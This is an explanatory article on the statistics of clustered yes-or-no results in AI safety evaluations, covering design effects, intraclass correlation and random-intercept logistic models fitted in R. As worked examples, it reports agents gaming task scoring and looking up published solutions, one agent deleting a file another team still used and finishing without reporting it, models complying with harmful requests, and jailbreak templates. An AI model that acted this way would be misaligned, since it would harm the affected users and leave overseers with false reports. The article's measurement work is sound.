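# Clustered yes-or-no results in AI safety evaluations: random-intercept models, intraclass correlation and confidence intervals

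## How safety evaluations produce clustered yes-or-no results

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves badly in situations where bad behaviour could do harm. Evaluators give the model a set of prompts or tasks, and a human or automatic grader marks each result yes or no, for example according to whether the model complied with a harmful request or cheated on a task. The main figure reported is the share of yeses. Its reliability depends on both the number of results and how independent they are. Results often come in clusters that have something in common, such as a topic, a wording or a piece of software, and results in the same cluster tend to come out the same way.

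A current example comes from the security startup Gray Swan, which launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, where an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools) games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. It also reports that the 25 scenarios are spread across 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without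 filing a report.

Faisal doesn't give the number of variants per scenario, so the number of runs can only be estimated. One variant per scenario would mean 125 runs per model, and every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%. The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon fit this, but Grok's 50.9% and the 4.1% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 don't, so some scenarios probably have several variants and the total is probably higher. Gray Swan's overview page lists the scores without error bars. Faisal quotes a single range, 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, without saying how it was calculated.

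Even when the number of runs is known, a score near 50% could come from two different kinds of agent. One cheats on about half its runs in every scenario, while the other cheats every time in 13 scenarios and never in the remaining 12. Each extra run of the first agent adds information, but repeating a scenario with the second adds none, so a thousand runs across the 25 scenarios would reveal no more than one run of each. The usual formula for an error bar doesn't distinguish between the two agents.

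### The standard error and the independence behind it

Statisticians call a result that can only be yes or no a Bernoulli outcome, and code it as 1 or 0. It has one parameter, the probability p of a 1, and its variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and shrinks to nothing at 0 and 1. The observed proportion p̂ is the number of 1s divided by the number of results n, and it serves as the estimate of p. A second set of n results would give a somewhat different proportion. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble (strictly, the standard deviation of the proportion over many imagined repeats of the evaluation). For independent results, its estimate is

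SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true proportion, p, in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, where p̂ is the observed proportion and SE is its standard error.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompt wordings, for a total of 1,518 runs, or 506 per wording. Under the baseline wording, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, which corresponds to 167 of 506. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and the Wald interval runs from 28.9% to 37.1%.

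Independence enters through the n in the denominator. The variance of a sum of results is

Var(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) = Σ Var(Yᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs and the covariance measures how far two results rise and fall together. Two results are independent if, for someone who already knows p, learning the first leaves the odds of the second unchanged. Their covariance is then zero. With independent results only the first sum survives. It equals np(1 − p), and dividing by n² turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the proportion, p(1 − p)/n. If results in a cluster tend to agree, their covariances are positive and the formula leaves them out, so the interval comes out too narrow, by an amount that depends on the size of the clusters and the strength of the agreement.

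The 506 runs almost certainly break this condition. Each task appears in 22 of them and each model in 23. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions, and if a task's solution is online, every model that can search could cheat on it in the same way.

The Wald interval has a separate problem when the proportion is near 0 or 1. For one cheat in 125 runs, it extends from −0.8% to 2.4%, although a cheating rate cannot be negative. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluations, uses the Wilson interval for proportions because it performs better near 0 and 1. For the same data, the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 4.4%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. All three are "naive binomial intervals" that treat every result as independent, so switching between them does not account for clustering.

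### What results can have in common

The simplest case is several runs of one prompt. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that it was facing a test of its own ability at chess, with the chess engine Stockfish available. The model used the engine in all 20 runs. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition about relying on one's own thinking, and the model did not use the engine in any of five runs. The Wilson interval for the first 20 runs is 84% to 100%. That interval is fine for that exact prompt but nearly worthless for judging whether Astra cheats at chess, because all 20 runs came from a single prompt and a small change to it reversed the result.

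Repeated runs agree less strongly in other evaluations. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 test cases for attacks that reach an agent through its "skills", the add-on instructions it loads, and the researchers ran 60 of the cases three times. The number of successful attacks was the same each time in 16 of 30 risk categories, and it varied by at most one in 27. The paper takes this as a sign that its results are reasonably robust. This is partly fair, but the categories averaged only two repeated cases each, so the counts could not vary much. If repeats are stable, they also add little information, so three runs of 60 cases provide less information than 180 different cases would.

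Results for prompts on the same topic also tend to agree, since safety training often deals with a subject as a whole. A model that has refused nine questions about nerve agents will probably refuse a tenth. The 155 cases in SkillSafetyBench fall into six domains and 30 categories, with about five cases per category, so a weakness in one category could add about five yeses to the total. How much this clustering should widen the confidence interval depends on whether the 30 categories are a sample from a broader range of risks or all the risks of interest.

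Clustering also arises when benchmark writers build many prompts from one pattern or seed. A writer can take a single jailbreak (a wording meant to get past a model's refusals), leave a gap in it and fill the gap with fifty different requests. If the model has learned to recognise the jailbreak, all fifty attempts fail. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 47.5% of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size, though not all of those examples necessarily come from templates. A shared wording can have a large effect on results. In the Dreadnode study, the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on the same tasks with the same models.

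Tasks in one simulated environment share its files, tools and faults. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios use 11 environments, an average of more than two scenarios per environment. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a more extreme case, in which three models were tested on a single "cyber range", a practice network called Zero Energy. The models looked for a way in that nobody had deliberately planted. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its tests there. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. One would expect all-or-nothing results like these if a model that can find a route through this network finds it nearly every time. An evaluator learns much more from them about Zero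 Energy than about corporate networks in general.

Finally, models can form clusters, because developers often build several from the same base or with much the same data. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) mention in passing that they expect models with similar parameterizations to perform similarly, but they don't test this. Gray Swan's ranking partly fits that expectation. The four lowest rates of cheating all belong to OpenAI models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1%. But Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, scored 14.1%, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is only a rough guide to which models belong together. How models cluster matters for any figure that averages over them, such as the 33.0% above.

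### Nested and crossed groups

Clusters can be nested or crossed. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other, as when each item (one test prompt or task) belongs to one topic. Two factors are crossed if each level of one is combined with many levels of the other, as when an evaluator runs every item with every prompt template. The invented results below contain both arrangements, and a 1 means that the model complied with a harmful request.

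| Topic | Item | Plain wording | Role-play wording | Story wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | F1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud | F2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Malware | M1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malware | M2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weapons | W1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | W2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The six items are nested in three topics, and each item appears in all three wordings. The model complied in 7 of 18 cells, or 39%, with a Wald interval from 16% to 61%. The 1s are clustered, with four in the two fraud items and five in the role-play wording. Because every cell belongs to both a topic and a wording, grouping the results by topic alone would miss the agreement among cells that share a wording.

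Most real designs combine nesting and crossing. Luettgau and colleagues describe the typical design as repeats nested within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. In their description, several models run on the same tasks, so the models are crossed with all the other factors. Gray Swan's benchmark seems to have the same structure, with runs nested within variants, variants within scenarios and scenarios within environments, and 20 models crossed with all of these. The Dreadnode study crosses all three of its factors, with one run for each combination of model, task and wording.

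### How often evaluations report uncertainty

A missing error bar matters most when a score is near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety rule that is triggered when a model gets more than 25% of a benchmark right. The rule would treat scores of 24.9% and 25.1% differently, although an evaluation of ordinary size can't distinguish them.

Most published benchmarks come without any measure of uncertainty. The figure usually cited comes from a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that 16.0% of 445 articles introducing a benchmark (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers selected these articles from 46,114 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, first by keyword and automatic screening and then with 29 expert reviewers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*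 (Arawjo, 2026) cites the figure a little more loosely, as the share of papers that "report any statistics".

The number may not describe safety evaluations in 2026 well, because the articles date from 2018 to 2024 and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. The review may also miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Much safety testing now happens outside conferences, as Gray Swan's tracker illustrates. There is less evidence about safety work specifically. Luettgau and colleagues write that most evaluation reports give no uncertainty, but they don't count them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and call for "robust probabilistic metrics". Among newer agent benchmarks, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) acknowledges in its checklist that its main table has no error bars and that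 its supplementary experiments are single runs.

Arawjo notes that two widely used evaluation tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, offer no uncertainty estimates. In proposed guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST ask for confidence intervals, but Arawjo says such requests often come without a recommended method.

According to Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI companies that draw error bars mostly extend them one standard error either side of the score. Such bars capture the true value only about 68% of the time, and they are often unlabelled. The evaluation group METR was the only one Arawjo had come across that plotted 95% intervals. Even when a score has an error bar, readers may not be able to tell whether it accounts for clusters. Anthropic labelled some recent results as "bootstrap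 sampling within problems", a method that resamples the data many times and measures how much the score varies, but did not specify what the bars showed. If the resampling covers only the repeated runs of each problem, the bars show how much the score would vary if the same problems were rerun, but not how much it would vary with different problems.

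## How clustering widens a binomial confidence interval

In an invented evaluation, a model receives 500 harmful requests, 25 on each of 20 topics, and complies with 50 of them. The naive Wald interval around this 10% runs from 7.4% to 12.6%. The numbers of harmful replies per topic are 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. These counts have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with the standard deviation of about 1.5 expected if the topic made no difference.

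### The correlation between two results from one cluster

Suppose that each topic j has a true rate pⱼ, the share of harmful replies the model would give to an endless supply of prompts on that topic. Across the wider population of topics, these rates have mean p and variance τ². Now pick a topic at random and run two of its prompts, with results Y and Y′. Within the topic the two results are independent, so both are 1 with probability pⱼ². The average of pⱼ² over all topics is p² + τ², and subtracting p × p leaves a covariance of τ². Each result has variance p(1 − p), so the correlation between them is

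ρ = τ² / [p(1 − p)].

This is the response-scale intraclass correlation. It is 0 when every topic has the same true rate, and 1 when the model always complies on some topics and never on the rest. (Logistic models also give a latent-scale figure, usually larger, which does not belong in the formulas below.)

In the running example, ρ is about 0.09, by a calculation given further on. Even with ρ this small, the topics differ substantially. Because p(1 − p) is also 0.09, τ² is 0.0081, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points around a mean of 10%. If one prompt on a topic draws a harmful reply, the chance that another prompt on that topic will do so is p + ρ(1 − p), or 18% instead of 10%.

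Because p appears in the denominator, ρ can change with the overall rate even if the topics are the same. For this reason, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, recommends estimating ρ separately in each arm. An evaluator should be just as wary of taking ρ from a model that complies with 30% of requests and using it for one that complies with 2%.

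### The design effect and the corrected interval

In the formula for the variance of a sum, a cluster of m results contributes m variances of p(1 − p). It also contributes m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), counting each pair in both orders. Its total therefore has variance mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Different clusters are independent of one another, so J clusters have J times this variance. Dividing by n², where n = Jm, gives the variance of the proportion:

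Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Clustering multiplies the naive variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and so multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewers save travel by visiting several households in one neighbourhood, but neighbours tend to resemble one another. Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in *Survey Sampling* (1965) for the ratio of the variance under the actual design to the variance under simple random sampling. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) applies Kish's formula to text classifiers tested on several texts per person. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to safety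 benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, a value Kaur chose as an illustration and did not measure, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

For the running example, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.09 = 3.16, so the 500 results carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.34 to 2.38 percentage points. Multiplying it by the usual 1.96 gives an interval from 5.3% to 14.7%, which is still slightly too narrow because 20 topics give only a rough estimate of how much topics vary. The standard remedy is to replace 1.96 with the matching value from a t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, with 19 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of topics). That value is 2.093, which widens the interval to 5.0% to 15.0%, almost twice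 the width of the naive one.

A simple check is to treat the 20 topic rates as 20 ordinary measurements and ignore the individual prompts. The rates have a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 2.40 points, and the interval again runs from 5.0% to 15.0%.

The design effect depends on the product of ρ and cluster size, so a tiny correlation can matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, which still gave a design effect of 1.88. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.036, had a design effect of 31.5.

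Real topics rarely have equal numbers of prompts. If topic j has mⱼ prompts, the same counting of pairs gives

design effect = 1 + (Σmⱼ²/n − 1)ρ.

Anglin follows Kish in using the plain average cluster size instead of Σmⱼ²/n, which is a reasonable approximation when the clusters are similar in size. But Σmⱼ²/n is never smaller than the average, so using the average can only make the design effect too small. If the 500 prompts were split so that ten topics had 5 each and ten had 45, the average would still be 25, but Σmⱼ²/n would be 41 and the design effect would be 4.6 instead of 3.16.

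### Why a better binomial interval does not help

For 50 harmful replies in 500, the Wilson interval is 7.7% to 12.9% and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 7.5% to 13.0%. Both correct the Wald interval's small-sample errors, but neither is much wider than the Wald interval because both still treat the 500 results as independent.

Ignoring clustering lowers coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. With a design effect of 3.16, a naive 95% interval should cover the true rate only about 73% of the time. Anglin's simulations can be used to check this kind of prediction. They involved a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that was right about 90% of the time, with ρ at about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples at each sample size, from 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts per person. Without an adjustment for clustering, the Agresti-Coull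 interval, a close relative of Wilson's that adds two successes and two failures to the data, covered the true rate only about 65% of the time, compared with the 66% predicted by the design effect formula.

Putting the effective sample size into the better formula does help. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, describe a common approach in which n becomes the effective sample size and the count becomes the observed proportion times that size. Anglin also multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² to allow for the number of clusters. In the running example, this reduces the effective sample size from 158 to 139 and makes the count 13.9, which gives a Wilson interval of 6.0% to 16.1%. This interval sits a little higher than the t-based one because Wilson's method pulls the midpoint towards 50%.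 In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval with both adjustments covered the true rate 94.7% of the time.

Kaur objects to using adjusted counts in the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact for a whole number of independent trials, because 13.9 failures in 139 trials is not a real binomial result. Kaur would report the exact interval on the raw counts next to one from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the true rate vary between clusters. Kaur is right that the adjusted interval loses the guarantee of exactness, but it has a long history as an approximation. Graubard and Korn (1998) proposed a modified binomial interval for survey data in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. In limited simulations, it had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution.

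Franco and colleagues tested the substitution across 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, correlation and other settings. The Wald interval did badly even with the true effective sample size. When the other intervals had coverage below 95%, it was mainly because the effective sample size had to be estimated. Estimating it from a single ρ shared by all clusters worked better than estimating it from the scatter of the cluster totals. With a shared ρ, Clopper-Pearson's coverage was never more than 1.5 percentage points below 95%, but the interval was often wider than necessary, so they prefer Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval. Their largest clusters had only seven members, and coverage tended to fall as clusters grew, so Anglin's results are a better guide for topics with 25 prompts.

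### Why more prompts per topic soon stop helping

Writing n as Jm, the variance of the proportion becomes

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/J] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Adding more prompts per topic shrinks only the last term. As m grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ/J, which is τ²/J, and the effective sample size approaches J/ρ. The remaining uncertainty comes from which 20 topics were drawn. With ρ = 0.09, the limit on the effective sample size is 222, and the running example has already reached 71% of it.

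| Prompts per topic | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.36 | 74 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.81 | 110 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 500 | 3.16 | 158 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5.41 | 185 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 9.91 | 202 | 4.4 |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 222 | 4.2 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 prompts on the same 20 topics narrows the half-width from 5.0 to 4.6 points, while using the extra 500 prompts on 20 new topics would narrow it to about 3.4. Anglin's planning figures show the same pattern. With 400 texts, a rate of 90% and ρ = 0.1, the half-width is 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 with 50. Writing prompts on a new topic may well cost more than varying old ones, but at these values, varying old prompts would be the better use of money only if new topics were very expensive.

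With a single cluster, the ceiling J/ρ becomes 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that it takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) results from one cluster to match n₀ independent ones. At ρ = 0.09, matching ten independent prompts takes 91 prompts on the same topic, and no number of prompts on that topic can match twelve independent ones.

The ceiling is far lower when a cluster consists of repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each answer in a test set ten times. The correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Variants of a question can be correlated about as strongly. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each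 rule produced about 45 questions with a correlation near 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40.

### Estimating ρ from the counts

The simplest estimate of ρ comes from a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter inside them. For J clusters of equal size m, with observed rates p̂ⱼ, the two mean squares are

MSB = mΣ(p̂ⱼ − p̂)² / (J − 1) and MSW = mΣp̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ) / (n − J).

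MSW estimates the variance within a topic. MSB estimates the same quantity plus mτ², so the difference between them, divided by m, estimates τ². The resulting formula, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* applies to yes-or-no outcomes as well as continuous ones, is

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW].

In the running example, MSB is 0.288 and MSW is 0.082, which gives ρ̂ = 0.091. When clusters differ in size, the average size can replace m.

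The ANOVA estimator was built for continuous measurements, but it can also be applied to 0s and 1s because its derivation uses only means and variances. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a health survey in Tanzania, chose it because earlier studies had found that it performs well for both kinds of outcome. It tends to give slightly low estimates, according to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*. *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data* (Ridout, 1999) compared many alternatives in simulations and identified several useful ones.

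One alternative, the Fleiss-Cuzick estimator, can be computed by counting pairs with different results when clusters are equal in size. The 20 topics contain 6,000 pairs of prompts on the same topic, and in 988 of them, or 16.5%, one reply was harmful and the other was not. If results within a topic were unrelated, the expected share would be 2p(1 − p), or 18%. One minus the ratio of the observed share to the expected share gives ρ̂ = 0.085. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* used the general version to measure how far animals on the same farm shared a gene variant.

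The difference between 0.091 and 0.085 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. Smith's large-sample approximation, which the diabetes study used for its confidence intervals, gives the ANOVA estimate a standard error of about 0.04. The data are therefore compatible with values of ρ from roughly 0.02 to 0.17, and with design effects from 1.4 to 5. These ranges are rough because the approximation assumes normally distributed data.

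An estimate of ρ can also be negative, which happens when MSB is smaller than MSW. If ρ is defined by the true rates, its true value can't be negative, because τ² is a variance. If it is defined as the correlation between pairs, it can fall as low as −1/(m − 1), where the design effect is zero. Negative correlation occurs when results within a cluster balance each other. Suppose a benchmark writer gives every topic 5 mild requests and 20 extreme ones, and the model complies with all the mild requests and none of the extreme ones. Every topic then scores exactly 20%, the estimate is −1/24, and the naive interval is too wide. Without a balanced design like this, a negative estimate is probably due to chance, since about half of all estimates fall below zero when the true ρ is zero. *Resolution Diagnostics* sets its few negative values, none below −0.0003, to zero before computing design effects.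 That seems the right default for a safety evaluation, because it never makes the interval narrower than the naive one.

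## The random-intercept logistic model and how it is fitted

The ANOVA estimate of ρ needs only the totals for each topic, but it does not show how the topics differ, and it is hard to extend to designs with several sources of clustering. A random-intercept logistic model solves both problems. It is the simplest generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression with random effects for outcomes such as 0/1 results.

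### The model and its assumptions

For result i on topic j, the model is

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pⱼ), log[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] = β₀ + bⱼ, bⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is topic j's true rate of harmful replies. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds, or logit. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Log-odds can take any value, so a shift of any size still gives a rate between 0 and 1. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds for a topic in the middle of the distribution. The random intercept bⱼ is topic j's shift from β₀, and σ is the standard deviation of these shifts.

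For the 20 topics of the running example, maximum likelihood, described below, gives β₀ = −2.56 and σ = 0.99. The middle topic therefore has a rate of 7.2%. About two-thirds of topics should have rates between 3% and 17%, and 95% should have rates between 1% and 35%. The middle topic's rate is below the overall rate of 10% because, at low rates, an upward shift in log-odds adds more percentage points than an equal downward shift removes.

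The model assumes that results on the same topic are independent once bⱼ is known. This assumption fails if some of the 25 prompts are paraphrases of one another or repeated runs, because their results agree more closely than the topic alone would explain.

In the model, the shifts also follow a normal distribution. An agent that always cheats in 13 scenarios and never in the other 12 would produce two clumps of shifts, which a normal distribution describes badly. With 20 topics, milder departures from normality are hard to detect.

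All results on a topic share the same shift, so every pair of them has the same correlation, which can't be negative. The model therefore can't properly represent the earlier benchmark in which every topic scored exactly 20%. The closest it can get is σ = 0.

Finally, the model assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its shift. Red-teamers often break this assumption without noticing. If they find a weakness and write 60 more prompts about it, the largest topics are also the worst ones. The formula has no term for this, so the fitted centre of the distribution moves towards the topics with the most prompts.

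### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of β₀ and σ. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make it largest. If the shift b of a topic were known, its rate would be p(b) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + b)), and a particular sequence with y harmful replies in m would have probability p(b)^y [1 − p(b)]^(m − y). Since b is unknown, the calculation averages over all its possible values, weighting each by its normal density. Topics are independent of one another, so the likelihood is a product over the J topics:

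L(β₀, σ) = ∏ⱼ ∫ p(b)^yⱼ [1 − p(b)]^(mⱼ − yⱼ) × [1/(σ√(2π))] e^(−b²/(2σ²)) db.

The integral has no closed form. The logistic part has a power of 1 + e^(β₀ + b) in the denominator, the normal part has e raised to a negative multiple of b², and no standard function has their product as its derivative. The beta-binomial model avoids this problem by giving the rates a beta distribution, which yields an integral that can be solved exactly for binomial counts. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale extends more easily to other predictors and other kinds of cluster, but it requires a numerical approximation.

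Stringer (2023), in *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models*, points out that with a single grouping factor, the likelihood splits into a product of low-dimensional integrals, one per cluster. Crossed random effects, such as topics and templates together, don't split this way. Approximating each integral introduces a small error, and the total error grows with the number of clusters, so an approximation that is good enough for 20 topics may be too crude for 2,000.

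### Ways of computing it

Penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL), which Breslow and Clayton proposed in 1993, avoids the exact likelihood. It starts from a guess at each topic's rate, p, and turns every 0 or 1 into a continuous "working response", the current log-odds plus (y − p)/[p(1 − p)]. It then fits an ordinary linear mixed model to these values, updates the rates and repeats until the estimates settle. PQL is fast and handles complicated designs, but it treats the working responses as roughly normal, and a handful of 0s and 1s is far from normal. With binary data it tends to underestimate σ².

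The Laplace approximation estimates the integral by replacing the integrand with a bell curve, whose area is known. The bell curve peaks at the same value of b as the integrand, with the same height and curvature there. The more results a cluster has, the closer its integrand is to a bell curve. According to *Asymptotic Results for Penalized Quasi-Likelihood Estimation in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024), Laplace estimates converge to the true values only if the clusters grow in size as well as in number.

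Adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature evaluates the integrand at several points around its peak, spaced according to the curvature there, and takes a weighted sum. With one point it is the Laplace approximation, and extra points account for skewness, which a symmetric bell curve cannot. Older, non-adaptive versions use the same points for every cluster. Stringer and Bilodeau (2022), in *Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Adaptive Quadrature*, prove that these versions fail as clusters grow, however many points they use, because the peak narrows and falls between the points.

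Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by treating the 20 shifts as unknowns alongside β₀ and σ. It samples combinations of values for these unknowns, each in proportion to how well it fits the data and the prior. The spread of the sampled values of σ shows how uncertain σ is. *Logistic random effects regression models* compares ten software implementations and divides them into those that integrate the random effects out and those that sample them by MCMC.

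MCMC requires a prior distribution for σ, and the choice of prior matters most when there are few clusters. Elliott, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian hierarchical push-forward method for cluster Randomized Controlled Trial power calculations*, use the same logistic model to plan a medical trial in a refugee camp in Bangladesh. They put a uniform prior on the latent-scale intraclass correlation, which they approximate as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), rather than on σ. This places half the prior weight on values of σ above 1.81. With a middle topic at 7.2%, σ = 1.81 would put about one topic in six above 32%. Data from twenty topics are enough to pull the estimate of σ well below 1.81, but data from four or five might not be, so an evaluator with few topics should refit the model under a second prior and report both results.

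### Which methods hold up with small clusters

*Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Binary Data* (Benedetti, Platt and Atherton, 2014) compared PQL with adaptive quadrature in 424 simulated scenarios, with 250 datasets each. Across all scenarios, the median error in the estimate of σ² was 29% of the true value with quadrature and 48% with PQL. The effect of cluster size is clearest in the scenarios with 1,500 results.

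| Clusters | Results per cluster | Median error in σ², quadrature | Median error in σ², PQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2 | 16% | 72% |
| 300 | 5 | 15% | 47% |
| 150 | 10 | 14% | 33% |
| 75 | 20 | 16% | 26% |
| 6 | 250 | 48% | 43% |

Both methods do badly in the last row because these errors include random scatter as well as systematic bias. Six clusters give only six draws from the distribution whose variance is being estimated, and more accurate integration can't make up for that. Quadrature is clearly better in the other rows, but its advantage shrinks as clusters grow.

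The Laplace approximation also performs poorly with small clusters. Stringer simulated 100 to 1,000 clusters of three to nine results, with large differences between clusters and both a random intercept and a random slope. The Laplace (one-point) estimates were badly biased and their confidence intervals had very poor coverage. Using enough quadrature points brought the bias close to zero and the coverage close to 95%. Stringer deliberately chose a hard case and expects the Laplace approximation to be adequate for larger clusters.

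A trial of treatments for toenail infection, with 294 patients and two to seven visits each, has become a standard test of these methods. The patients differ greatly. Stringer and Bilodeau's estimate of σ² was 20.8 with one quadrature point, 13.6 with five and 16.0 with 25. Going from one point to five therefore overcorrected the estimate, so five points were not enough.

They offer a rule for the minimum number of points, where J is the number of clusters and m is the size of the smallest:

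k = (3/2) log_m(J) − 2, rounded up.

For the toenail data, the formula gives 11 points. For the running example the result is below one, so the Laplace approximation should be adequate. The 60 test cases that SkillSafetyBench ran three times each would need four points. If any cluster has only one result, the formula gives infinity, which reflects the worst case and can't be used as a setting. Even when every cluster has more than one result, the rule is only a starting point, because it ignores σ. When Stringer refitted the toenail data, the estimates did not settle until about 17 points. Stringer advises adding points until the estimates stop changing, which takes little computation when there is one random intercept.

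PQL can be a safer choice than the Laplace approximation for testing an effect across a small number of clusters. Ferrari and Comelli (2016), in *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data*, measured how often tests gave a false alarm when the treatment had no effect. With 16 clusters of eight results and σ = 1.75, a test at the 5% level gave a false alarm 13% of the time with the Laplace approximation and 6.3% with PQL. PQL is still a poor choice for measuring clustering, where σ² itself is the quantity of interest.

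Sauzet and Peacock (2017), in *Binomial outcomes in dataset with some clusters of size two*, simulated data on premature babies, mostly single births, with 2% to 20% twins. PQL estimates were extremely unreliable. Quadrature did better when it converged, but in one set of scenarios with 500 clusters it failed to do so in 37% to 48% of datasets. When twins were too scarce, the model could not detect the correlation between them and gave much the same answer as a regression that ignored it. A benchmark of mostly unrelated prompts with a few paraphrased pairs has the same structure, so a small σ estimated from such data is weak evidence of how strongly paraphrases agree.

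### Fitting it in R

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the model takes one line:

`glmer(harmful ~ 1 + (1 | topic), data = results, family = binomial, nAGQ = 15)`

The data have one row per result. The first `1` stands for β₀, `(1 | topic)` for the random intercept, and `family = binomial` selects the logistic form. The last argument sets the number of quadrature points. Without it, lme4 uses the Laplace approximation. The package allows more than one point only for models with a single random intercept, so evaluators with more complicated designs must use the Laplace approximation or other software.

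### How a topic's estimate moves towards the rest

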